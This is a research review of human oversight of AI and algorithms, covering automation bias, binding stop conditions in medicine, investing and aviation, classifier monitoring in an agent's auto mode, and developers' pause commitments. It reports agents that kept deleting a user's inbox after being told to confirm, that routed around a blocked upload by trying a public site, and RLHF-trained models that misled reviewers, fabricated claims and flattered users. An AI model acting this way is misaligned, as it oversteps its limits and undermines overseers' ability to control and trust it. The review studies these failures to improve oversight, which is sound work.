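In a sample of 576 cases, the chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's note in 67% and disagreed in no more than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had written no diagnosis. Nobody established which of the chatbot's suggestions were wrong, so the trial doesn't measure how often specialists caught wrong suggestions or rejected correct ones. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so the suggestions probably had some influence.

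Working independently of the chatbot may not have helped the doctors either. In cases where the specialist's note agreed with the chatbot or was blank, expert raters gave the chatbot's diagnoses an average quality score of 4.5 out of 5 and the specialists' notes 2.5. The blank notes help explain the low score, but if the chatbot's reports really were better, doctors who ignored them were under-trusting it.

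### Whether required oversight protects flawed systems

In 2022 the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on evidence about poor human review, he argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. In his view, requiring human review can do harm, because it gives a false sense of security and makes a flawed or controversial system look acceptable. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for mistakes to the official who approved the output.

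Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that decision and present evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the proposal. This rule is also fixed in advance, but it applies to the agency instead of the individual reviewer.

In the bail study, most judges made a fairly good algorithm perform worse, which supports Green's doubts about reviewers but not his concern about flawed algorithms. The Allegheny screeners show that people can sometimes protect others from a faulty system. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude from them that people should remain free to contradict the machine.

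Green's proposal still has an advantage in that case. The screeners compensated for faulty scores one family at a time, but this did not repair the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Good individual review can hide a defect by preventing the failures that would have drawn attention to it, so someone at the organisation has to look for patterns across many overrides.

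Others accept much of Green's diagnosis but want to make human oversight work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users of AI agents have nearly all the responsibility for oversight but lack the means to carry it out, and that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills they need. They want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate reviewers and help them keep their skills. In their view, people must supervise agents while the agents are running because no test before release can cover everything an agent might do.

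In 2023, Johann Laux proposed designing oversight on the assumption that overseers are fallible too, with institutional safeguards such as collective decisions, limited terms of office and a duty to give reasons. This would keep the human reviewer but give other people the power to check the reviewer's work.

These replies do not fully address Green's claim, because better reviewers could make a system that should never have been adopted look even more respectable. His critics can reply that an agency might use the same system without any review if the law stopped requiring it. The studies of judges, managers and screeners cannot settle this disagreement, since they measure decisions made after an organisation has adopted an algorithm. To test Green's claim, researchers would need to compare which systems agencies adopt and abandon with and without a legal duty of human oversight.

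## Evidence on stop conditions from medicine, investment, aviation and AI development

None of the AI-review trials described so far tested a stop condition, a threshold fixed in advance at which work must halt. Yan's participants, for example, wrote rules about which actions an agent could take, but not about when it had to stop. The closest experiments and compliance records concern doctors, investors, managers and pilots, so they are only indirect evidence about people who review AI.

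A stop condition can end work too early or too late. Suppose a coding agent must give up after a set number of failed repair attempts. Each attempt has a 30% chance of success on tasks the agent can do and no chance on the others.

| Failed attempts before it must stop | Feasible tasks abandoned too early | Attempts wasted on each impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 3 |
| 5 | 17% | 5 |
| 10 | 3% | 10 |

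The best threshold depends on the resources an attempt uses and what the programmer loses when the agent abandons a feasible task. A study that counts only how often people stopped when the rule required it therefore omits the losses from stopping too early.

### Alerts that block a prescription

Doctors in US hospitals order drugs through software that warns them about allergies, wrong doses and dangerous combinations. They can override most of these alerts, and usually do. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites an analysis of 23 studies in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%.

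Many of those overrides were right. The share that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, and for alerts about drug interactions it ranged from 0% to 95%. Another analysis that AHRQ cites found that in most studies only 20–40% of alerts were clinically relevant. If 30 of 100 alerts are relevant, a doctor should override the other 70, but one who overrides 90 has ignored at least 20 of the 30 relevant alerts.

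Some hospitals have responded with hard stops. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define these as alerts that either prevent an action or let the user proceed only if a third party overrides them. Unlike an ordinary alert, which the doctor can waive, a hard stop is binding on the doctor, though someone else may be able to lift it.

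The best-known trial began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. It tested a "nearly" hard stop on a dangerous combination of drugs (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, most of them junior doctors, to the new alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned to warn them.

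The alert blocked the order unless the clinician called the pharmacy or entered the only reason the software accepted, which was that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts.

The same team also tested a weaker alert, which warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a commercial alert that needed no reply or one that required a response before they could continue. In both trials, the desired result was that the clinician did not reorder the drug after the alert.

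| | Alert that required a response | Nearly hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Alert that needed no reply | Telephone call from a pharmacist |
| Desired result with the new alert | 25% of 464 alerts | 57% of 194 alerts |
| Desired result in the comparison group | 28% of 560 alerts | 13.5% of 148 cases |

Requiring clinicians to respond had no detectable effect, while blocking the order had a large one. The two trials involved different drugs and comparison groups, so the gap between 25% and 57% does not exactly measure the effect of enforcement. Strom and Schinnar also describe clinicians with the hard stop as 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is a reduction in odds. Clinicians reordered the drug after 43% of alerts with the hard stop, about half the 86% without it.

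The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it preventively. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk serious enough to stop. Before the trial, the board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the comparison group.

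The rule's wording may have contributed, because it made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but did not mention patients who urgently needed warfarin. This is an example of Meehl's broken-leg problem, since the rule did not list every good reason to break it.

Nobody established whether the alert did more good than harm, because that would have required reviewing what happened to the patients who received both drugs. The alert appeared for 52 patients. If the 44-percentage-point difference between the groups applied to patients as well as to alerts, the hard stop prevented about 23 of them from taking both drugs, while four missed treatment. By this rough calculation, the hard stop did more good than harm unless a missed treatment was more than about six times as harmful as taking both drugs.

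The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. The clinicians may have learned that they could get the order through by calling the pharmacy. Even a software-enforced rule can therefore become less effective if people get used to working around it.

Hard stops may work better when they require a step than when they forbid a treatment. AHRQ cites a study of a hard stop that required doctors to test patients for hepatitis B before chemotherapy, which can reactivate the virus. With the hard stop, 99% of patients were tested, compared with 40% without it, and fewer had severe flare-ups of liver disease. A doctor can satisfy this rule by ordering a test, whereas the rule about warfarin left some doctors with no quick way to treat a patient who needed both drugs.

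### Orders that sell a losing investment

Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, a pattern economists call the disposition effect. Keeping a losing share resembles escalation of commitment. A stop-loss order is meant to prevent this by selling the share automatically if its price falls to a limit the investor chose in advance.

In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016) tested such orders on 72 people at a German university. Participants traded six imaginary assets for about 30 rounds, and in each round an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, but participants did not know which asset had which chance. A falling price was therefore a sign of a poor asset, and keeping assets that had lost value was usually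 a mistake.

One group traded without limits. A second group set an upper and a lower limit for each asset they bought, and the software sold the asset when its price reached either one. A third group set the same kinds of limits, but the software only reminded them of their plan and left the selling to them. The table gives the average share of selling opportunities that participants took.

| | No limits | Limits with a reminder | Limits with automatic sale |
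|---|---|---|---|
| Losing assets sold | 5.9% | 5.0% | 25.2% |
| Winning assets sold | 14.1% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Difference (disposition effect) | 8.2 points | 8.8 points | −10.6 points |

Automatic selling removed the average bias, while reminders made no detectable difference. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) draw the same conclusion in the published version, *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*. They think participants benefited from being able to commit to a loss before it happened.

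However, the limits were not binding. Participants could change them in any round or set them so far from the current price that they would never apply. They could also immediately buy back an asset the software had sold, at the same price. If a participant did nothing when a limit was reached, the asset was sold in the automatic-sale group but kept in the reminder group.

An older experiment supports this interpretation. In 1998 Weber and Camerer had software sell all of the participants' shares at the start of each trading period. Participants could buy back the losing shares but generally didn't, and the disposition effect shrank. A stop condition that people can waive may therefore still work if continuing requires a new decision. An AI agent with such a condition would halt after spending a set amount and start again only if the user told it to, instead of showing a warning and carrying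 on.

Two details make the result less certain. First, the researchers could calculate the bias of 22 people with automatic sale, but seven of them set no real limits, and the software sold nothing for those seven before the final round. Their average bias was still −7.8 points, not far from the −12.4 points of the 13 who set both limits. With so few people this may be chance, but it suggests that selling by software was not the only cause. Second, the researchers ran the reminder group in a separate session, so they did not randomly assign people between that group and the others at the same time.

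The experiment's design also gave stopping an advantage. An asset's chance of rising never changed, so an asset that had fallen was likely to be a poor one. In a real market, a stop-loss order can trigger the sale of a sound share just before it recovers. Similarly, an AI agent that has failed five times may succeed on the sixth attempt.

### Targets for abandoning a project

In experiments on escalation, participants typically put money into a project, learn that it is doing badly, and decide how much more to spend. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to make people respond to the bad news. One of the three most effective was to set a minimum target in advance, with the understanding that missing it would lead to a change of policy. The others were to make failure less threatening and to judge people by how they made the decision rather than by its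 outcome.

The person who sets such a target can waive it after missing it, unless somebody else enforces it. The target might still help by making a poor result harder to explain away. A manager who has written that sales below 10,000 units mean failure would find it awkward to call 8,000 a promising start.

A later experiment with managers who had launched a new product did not confirm this benefit. Managers who committed themselves to their own stopping rule were hardly less likely to persist with a failing product. They interpreted information in ways that made the launch look more successful than it was, and the researchers thought the managers had found it hard to choose an accurate threshold in a complicated market. A well-informed stopping rule from an outside source worked better, reducing both the distortion and the tendency to continue.

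This fits Ariely and Wertenbroch's finding that students did better with deadlines set by the experimenters than with deadlines they set themselves. In both cases, the people who had to follow the rule were poor at choosing its terms. A programmer who has never measured how often an agent recovers after five failures has little basis for setting the limit at five rather than ten. A software company with records of many sessions could estimate that recovery rate.

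Fixed limits can also make people quit too soon. In 1995 Chip Heath reported experiments in which people set mental budgets for a project and stopped when their total spending exceeded the budget, even when a further investment would have earned more than it cost. Money already spent led them to abandon a good investment, the reverse of escalation. A spending cap on an AI agent has the same weakness, because the amount the agent has spent does not show how close it is to finishing.

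### Landings that pilots should abandon

Airlines have used a stop condition for decades. When an aircraft descends below a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, its speed, position and rate of descent must be within certain limits. If they are not, the approach is "unstable", and airline rules require the crew to go around (climb away and try again). The crew do not have to judge whether they could still land safely.

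The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that studies aviation safety, estimated in its 2017 report on go-around decisions that crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Roughly 3.5–4% of approaches are unstable, so in 1,000 approaches crews would break the criteria for a stable approach 35 to 40 times and go around about once. Crews can waive the rule even though it is mandatory, because nothing in the aircraft carries it out.

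The Foundation's project also surveyed more than 2,000 pilots about unstable approaches they had flown. Those who had landed anyway recalled less discussion in the cockpit and less awareness of the danger than those who had gone around. Many thought the criteria were unrealistic and their managers would tolerate a landing. The pilots answered from memory, though, and someone who has landed safely may remember the approach as less dangerous than it was.

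These answers suggest that investment in the task is only part of the explanation. A crew close to the runway has a strong reason to finish, as self-binding theory would predict. But pilots also learn from experience that an unstable approach nearly always ends in a normal landing, much as a programmer learns that most permission requests are harmless.

The pilots' complaint about the criteria may be justified. If the limits classify many safe approaches as unstable, a crew that ignores them may be using good judgment, like a doctor who dismisses an irrelevant alert. The Foundation accepted part of this argument and recommended that airlines revise the criteria, including the height at which crews must go around. Pilots might take a narrower rule more seriously.

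Compliance could rise after such a change without flying becoming safer. Looser limits would require go-arounds only for the worst approaches, and crews might already have gone around more often in those. Airlines would need to check whether hard landings and runway overruns became less common.

Full compliance would also create risks, because crews would go around from unstable approaches more than 30 times as often as they do now. About one in ten of the go-around reports that the Foundation considered described a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, though the true risk may be lower because pilots may be more likely to report a go-around that went wrong. A go-around is neither simple nor cheap, so it falls outside the cases where Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown.

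### Stopping an AI agent

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily enforce a limit, and that a person may intervene too late once an agent is working on its own.

The researcher had fixed a rule in advance, but its enforcement depended on the agent it was meant to restrain. A binding rule would be enforced by something other than the agent. For example, the mail service could refuse every deletion until the owner confirmed it on another screen, or it could block the agent after ten deletions in an hour. With the second rule, the owner could still lose up to ten messages, but the rule would work even if the owner was asleep. One incident cannot show how often agents ignore such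 instructions.

The auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code has a stop condition that the software enforces. After the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software returns to manual approval.

Limiting these attempts makes sense because an agent's second idea can be worse than its first. In one case inside the company, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

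The two thresholds detect different problems. In Anthropic's test, the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If these mistakes were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once in 16 million sets of three actions. In practice they will cluster, because the agent may try several versions of the same harmless command, but three blocks in a row still suggest that something about the task needs attention. The session limit is easier to reach by accident. At that rate, an agent would collect 20 mistaken blocks in about 5,000 actions, so a very long session could return to manual approval even though nothing dangerous had happened.

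After the stop, a person takes control, and in Anthropic's own experiment testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Someone whose agent has just been blocked three times has more warning than those testers had. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also caught more defects immediately after a visible failure, though the evidence for this was weak. But the user may be impatient to finish the task, and in manual mode can approve the kind of action the classifier just refused. The threshold therefore binds the agent, but the user still decides case by case.

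Anthropic does not report how many sessions reach either threshold or what users approve afterwards. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans, starting the following week. Many more people will then rely on automated review, including some who don't write software and may find it harder to judge a blocked action.

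A company could test stop conditions by randomly assigning sessions to different rules. Some sessions could return to manual approval after three blocked actions, others after six, and others could halt until a second person had looked at the log. Researchers could then count how many harmful actions occurred and how many sound tasks users abandoned under each rule.

### Developers' promises to pause

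AI companies have also announced conditions under which they would stop their own work. Their decisions depend on competition, money and law as well as judgement, so these cases illustrate what happens to such promises but cannot be used to measure a bias.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if a careful developer stops alone, it may only let less careful ones move ahead.

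Anthropic's argument differs from a tired reviewer's excuses, because a pause by one company may do little to reduce the overall risk. A promise that the company expects to break could also give the public false assurance. But competition is the main reason a pause harms a company, so an exception for close competition will tend to apply when the promise is hardest to keep, which is when a stop condition is meant to work.

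In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The framework, which OpenAI had revised in 2025, already called for halting development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The pause is a partial example of a company acting on a threshold it had set in advance. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September.

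Later that month the company shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The decision seems to have rested more on the company's judgement of the test results than on a published limit. A company can therefore hold back a product without a fixed rule, but an outsider could not have predicted which result would lead to a halt.

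Both companies would lose money by stopping, and each wrote its own threshold, decided whether a model had reached it and could revise the policy. The managers in the product-launch experiment were in a similar position when they set their own stopping rules, and a rule set by someone else restrained them more. The equivalent for a developer would be a threshold set and checked by a regulator or independent evaluator that could block a release.

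## How reviewers of AI differ from the people in the original studies

Skitka's students could look at a gauge to see whether their aid was right, and the managers in the escalation experiments had chosen the projects that were failing. A radiologist or licensing official who reviews an AI today may be unable to check it this way and may not be judging the results of their own choice. Seven differences of this kind affect how far the older findings apply, and researchers have directly tested only a few of them. The reviewers are also different people from those in the original studies, and results from one group may not hold in another.

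### Cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had also been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice.

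| Share of all these rounds | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

In both groups, rejecting right advice appears far more common than accepting wrong advice, probably because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as rejecting right advice. Rejections of right advice were reported in 45% of all rounds, but only about half of the rounds had right advice, so people would have rejected it roughly nine times in ten, which seems implausible.

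According to the paper, the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it includes more rounds than that would allow. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the AI should contradict people in about half of all rounds, however skilled they are. That would leave about 780 rounds for the public, but the analysis has 1,592. The study therefore probably can't show which error was more common, or that the two groups were equally reluctant to take good advice.

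The difference in over-trust is more reliable, because the measure includes only people who switched to a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of doing so was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The difference may have causes other than military training. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered. The cadets also did much better during practice, answering 77% correctly compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing.

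Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public took almost no notice of the description. Paying attention to testing is a good habit in general, but here the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Everyone used commit-first review, answering before they saw the advice, so the experiment cannot show how either group would have done without it. It does show that over-trust can differ by a factor of two between groups doing the same task.

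### When there is nothing to check against

Skitka's participants had gauges that were always right and took a moment to read. Some reviewers of AI can make a similar check. An endoscopist, for example, can look closely at a spot that software has marked on the bowel wall. In a 685-patient trial that Sánchez describes, such software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

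Checking a diagnosis from a language model takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why GPT-4 did not help the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but the trial did not test the idea. Some questions also have no agreed answer. If two experienced officials disagree about whether an applicant's business plan is credible, nobody can say whether accepting the AI's view was over-trust.

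Harder checks should increase over-trust, as they did in the maze studies. They may also increase under-trust, because a reviewer who cannot confirm a right answer may use their own instead. Kahn and colleagues could have examined this with their harder rounds, where part of the aircraft could be completely hidden and participants could not verify the advice. However, they left those rounds out of their analysis of accuracy.

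### Fluent reasons

An engine-fire warning gives a pilot a light and a sound, while a language model gives a reviewer reasons in confident prose and can produce more if the reviewer objects. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people in experiments on influence and manipulation. But influencing a reader is different from getting a mistake past someone whose job is to find it, so these results cannot be converted into an estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes.

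Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no direct test of this in the medical literature as of August 2026. A direct test would give reviewers the same answers in several forms, such as a bare conclusion, a hesitant explanation and a fluent one. It would need to include right answers as well as wrong ones, because good reasons should also persuade people to accept correct advice they would otherwise reject. If fluency increased acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, reviewers would make fewer errors overall when the AI is usually right and more when it is usually wrong.

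Explanations of AI outputs seldom reveal mistakes as clearly as the highlighted paths in the maze studies did. Sánchez notes that most methods compute an approximate explanation after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Tone can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

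### Outputs trained to win approval

Developers adjust language models according to people's ratings, whereas aircraft fire alarms aren't adjusted according to how much pilots like them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then makes outputs with high predicted ratings more likely. If the raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, training may make that mistake more common.

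Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models on human feedback makes their outputs harder to review. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and write programs. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
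|---|---|---|
| Questions; predicted human judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions; predicted preferences of chatbot users | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, the models were hardly better at either task, but people approved their outputs more often. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the increase. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, much like the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. The arguments for wrong answers had also become more consistent. Before training, an argument might start in favor of answer A and end in favor of B, an obvious sign to the reviewer that something was wrong.

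Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code, and their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports serious faults. During training, the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each passage, too little to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The model that supplied the reward was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for being convincing but could not check whether it was correct. Wen's team told them that the limits were intentional, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

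Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward while becoming less accurate. They reran only the version based on chatbot users' preferences and did not repeat the tests with people. The lower catch rates in Wen and colleagues' study are still evidence that people can find such outputs harder to review, but it is unclear whether ordinary training produces these outputs, and to what extent.

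Other studies are consistent with Wen's but do not measure how many errors reviewers catch. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80%. On a test set about products for sale, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the reward depended only on how far a model changed a listener's belief. In one test with a stubborn listener, training raised the number of invented claims from about one per game to more than six. Few developers would deliberately use such a reward, but the result suggests that a sceptical audience may not discourage fabrication if nobody checks the claims.

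*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The paper also cites evidence that human raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. In commit-first review, a flattering AI that receives the reviewer's answer before giving its own may simply agree, and the reviewer may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

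### When the AI is usually right

Skitka's unaided students responded correctly to nearly all the events in which the aid failed, so students who followed the aid when it was wrong would have done better using their own judgement. Many reviewers of AI have judgement that is not better than the AI's. In the earlier example of a licensing official who is right in 75% of cases and an AI that is right in 90%, the AI is right in three-quarters of their disagreements. If the official cannot tell which disagreements the AI gets wrong, the most accurate policy is to accept its answer every time, which gives a catch rate of zero.

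A reviewer can reasonably accept an output that turns out to be wrong. As AI improves, there are fewer wrong outputs to accept, so under-trust causes a larger share of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues tested this situation in their fact-checking experiment. When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did because they overrated their own impressions.

Reviewers' own skill may also decline, as Bainbridge warned. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before their centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain the difference. If the decline is real, doctors who rely on the AI may become less able to check it, which would give them more reason to defer to it.

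### Volume, speed and rare errors

An AI in ordinary use may fail far less often than the aid in Skitka's study, while producing far more for people to review. Kahn and colleagues describe a US Army unit in which 20 people using an AI targeting system performed as well as a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. Fewer people with less time for each decision should miss more errors, and the rare-target effect should make this worse.

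Researchers have studied these pressures separately, with mixed results. For example, time pressure did not make pathologists more likely to abandon a right answer, but it made the resulting estimates worse. Studying the pressures together at a realistic error rate is difficult because, if one output in 1,000 is wrong, 200 reviewers who each check 100 outputs will see only about 20 errors in total.

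Errors are not always rare, though. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a study of 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of cases. So many false alarms should push doctors towards under-trust, and they might then dismiss correct alerts too. A doctor who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would be over-trusting the model.

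### Experience that goes out of date

In the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated routine better when its reliability varied. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that reports the same pattern across studies. Frequent changes to AI models might therefore keep reviewers alert, but the routine's reliability changed every ten minutes within one session, while a language model may be updated without any visible sign.

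Bengio and colleagues report that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, and that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Reviewers may therefore keep treating a new model like the old one. They will then reject too much of its work on tasks where it has improved and accept too much on any where it has become worse, as can happen even when a model improves overall.

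Reviewers of AI may not have time to learn how reliable each version of a model is. Suppose a doctor consults a model ten times a week and the developer replaces it after three months. In those 130 consultations, a model that is wrong 1% of the time will make 1.3 errors on average, and one that is wrong 2% of the time will make 2.6. The doctor could hardly tell the two models apart even if she noticed every error. Longer experience does not guarantee better knowledge either. Doctors used the sepsis model routinely without recognising how poor it was, because each of them saw its alerts one patient at a time.

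None of the experiments described so far replaced the AI partway through and measured how long people's old habits lasted. Dratsch's mammography study came closest, since the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the errors began. However, every group saw those ten first, so their effect is unknown.

### Who chose the failing course

In an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976, business students put more money into a failing division if they had chosen to fund it themselves. The licensing official did not choose the application or the AI's recommendation, so refusing the application does not mean admitting a mistake. Outside reviewers should therefore be less prone to this kind of escalation than the people in the original studies, at least until they have approved many similar cases and a refusal would mean questioning their own record.

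A programmer who set an agent its task, approved its plan and waited six hours is much more like Staw's students. An AI developer has invested even more in its model. Bengio and colleagues point out that it can also lose customers to a less cautious company if it delays a release for further tests. Putting a new manager in charge may remove the wish to justify past choices, but the new manager would still have a commercial reason to continue.

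No trial of AI review described here has compared people who started a task with people who inherited it. A software company could make this comparison by handing a random half of its failing agent sessions to a second programmer. It would need to record how often the original and second programmers gave up and whether the task was still feasible, because a newcomer might abandon sound work that the original programmer understood better.

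### Which rules the differences favour

The value of commit-first review depends on which difference matters most in a given workplace. It lets reviewers form a view before they read the AI's persuasive reasons, but it adds work, and reviewers may stick with a poor guess when the AI is much more accurate than they are. The AI's persuasiveness is also a reason to make rules binding, because an AI that can argue for its answer might also persuade a reviewer to waive a rule.

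A fixed procedure can lose its value if a model is trained to pass it. Wen's programming model was rewarded for passing simple tests, and students who relied on simple tests of their own missed its errors. An organisation could keep some of its checks out of training and change them occasionally, but still choose them before each case arrives.

Standing permissions are useful when there are many requests, but each one rests on a judgement about a particular model. A company could set an expiry date for its permissions, or suspend them whenever the developer changes the model and restore them only after the new version passes a set of test cases. The limit on failed attempts before an agent must stop also needs to be revised, because a limit chosen for an older model may make a better one stop too soon.

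| Difference from the original studies | Expected effect | Direct test | Rules it strengthens | Rules it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quick check or agreed answer | More over-trust, and perhaps more under-trust | In part, with mazes of varying difficulty | Procedures that supply missing evidence | Commit-first review where the reviewer can only guess |
| Fluent reasons | More over-trust and less under-trust | None found for review; AI persuasion tested | Commit-first review; binding rules | Waivable rules |
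| Outputs trained to win approval | More over-trust | Yes, but the training method is in dispute | Checks kept out of training; commit-first review if the AI cannot see the first answer | Fixed checks that training can target |
| AI more accurate than the reviewer | Under-trust causes a larger share of errors | Yes, in fact-checking | Standing permissions; limits on overrides | Commit-first review |
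| High volume, high speed and rare errors | More over-trust | Each tested separately, often without AI | Standing permissions; limits on workload | Commit-first review and long procedures for every case |
| Frequent changes of model | Under-trust after improvements, over-trust after declines | None among these trials | Stop conditions that an update triggers | Permissions and thresholds based on an older model |
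| Reviewer did not choose the course | Less escalation by outside reviewers than by programmers or developers | None in AI review | Binding stop conditions for programmers and developers | Stop conditions meant to curb escalation by outside reviewers |
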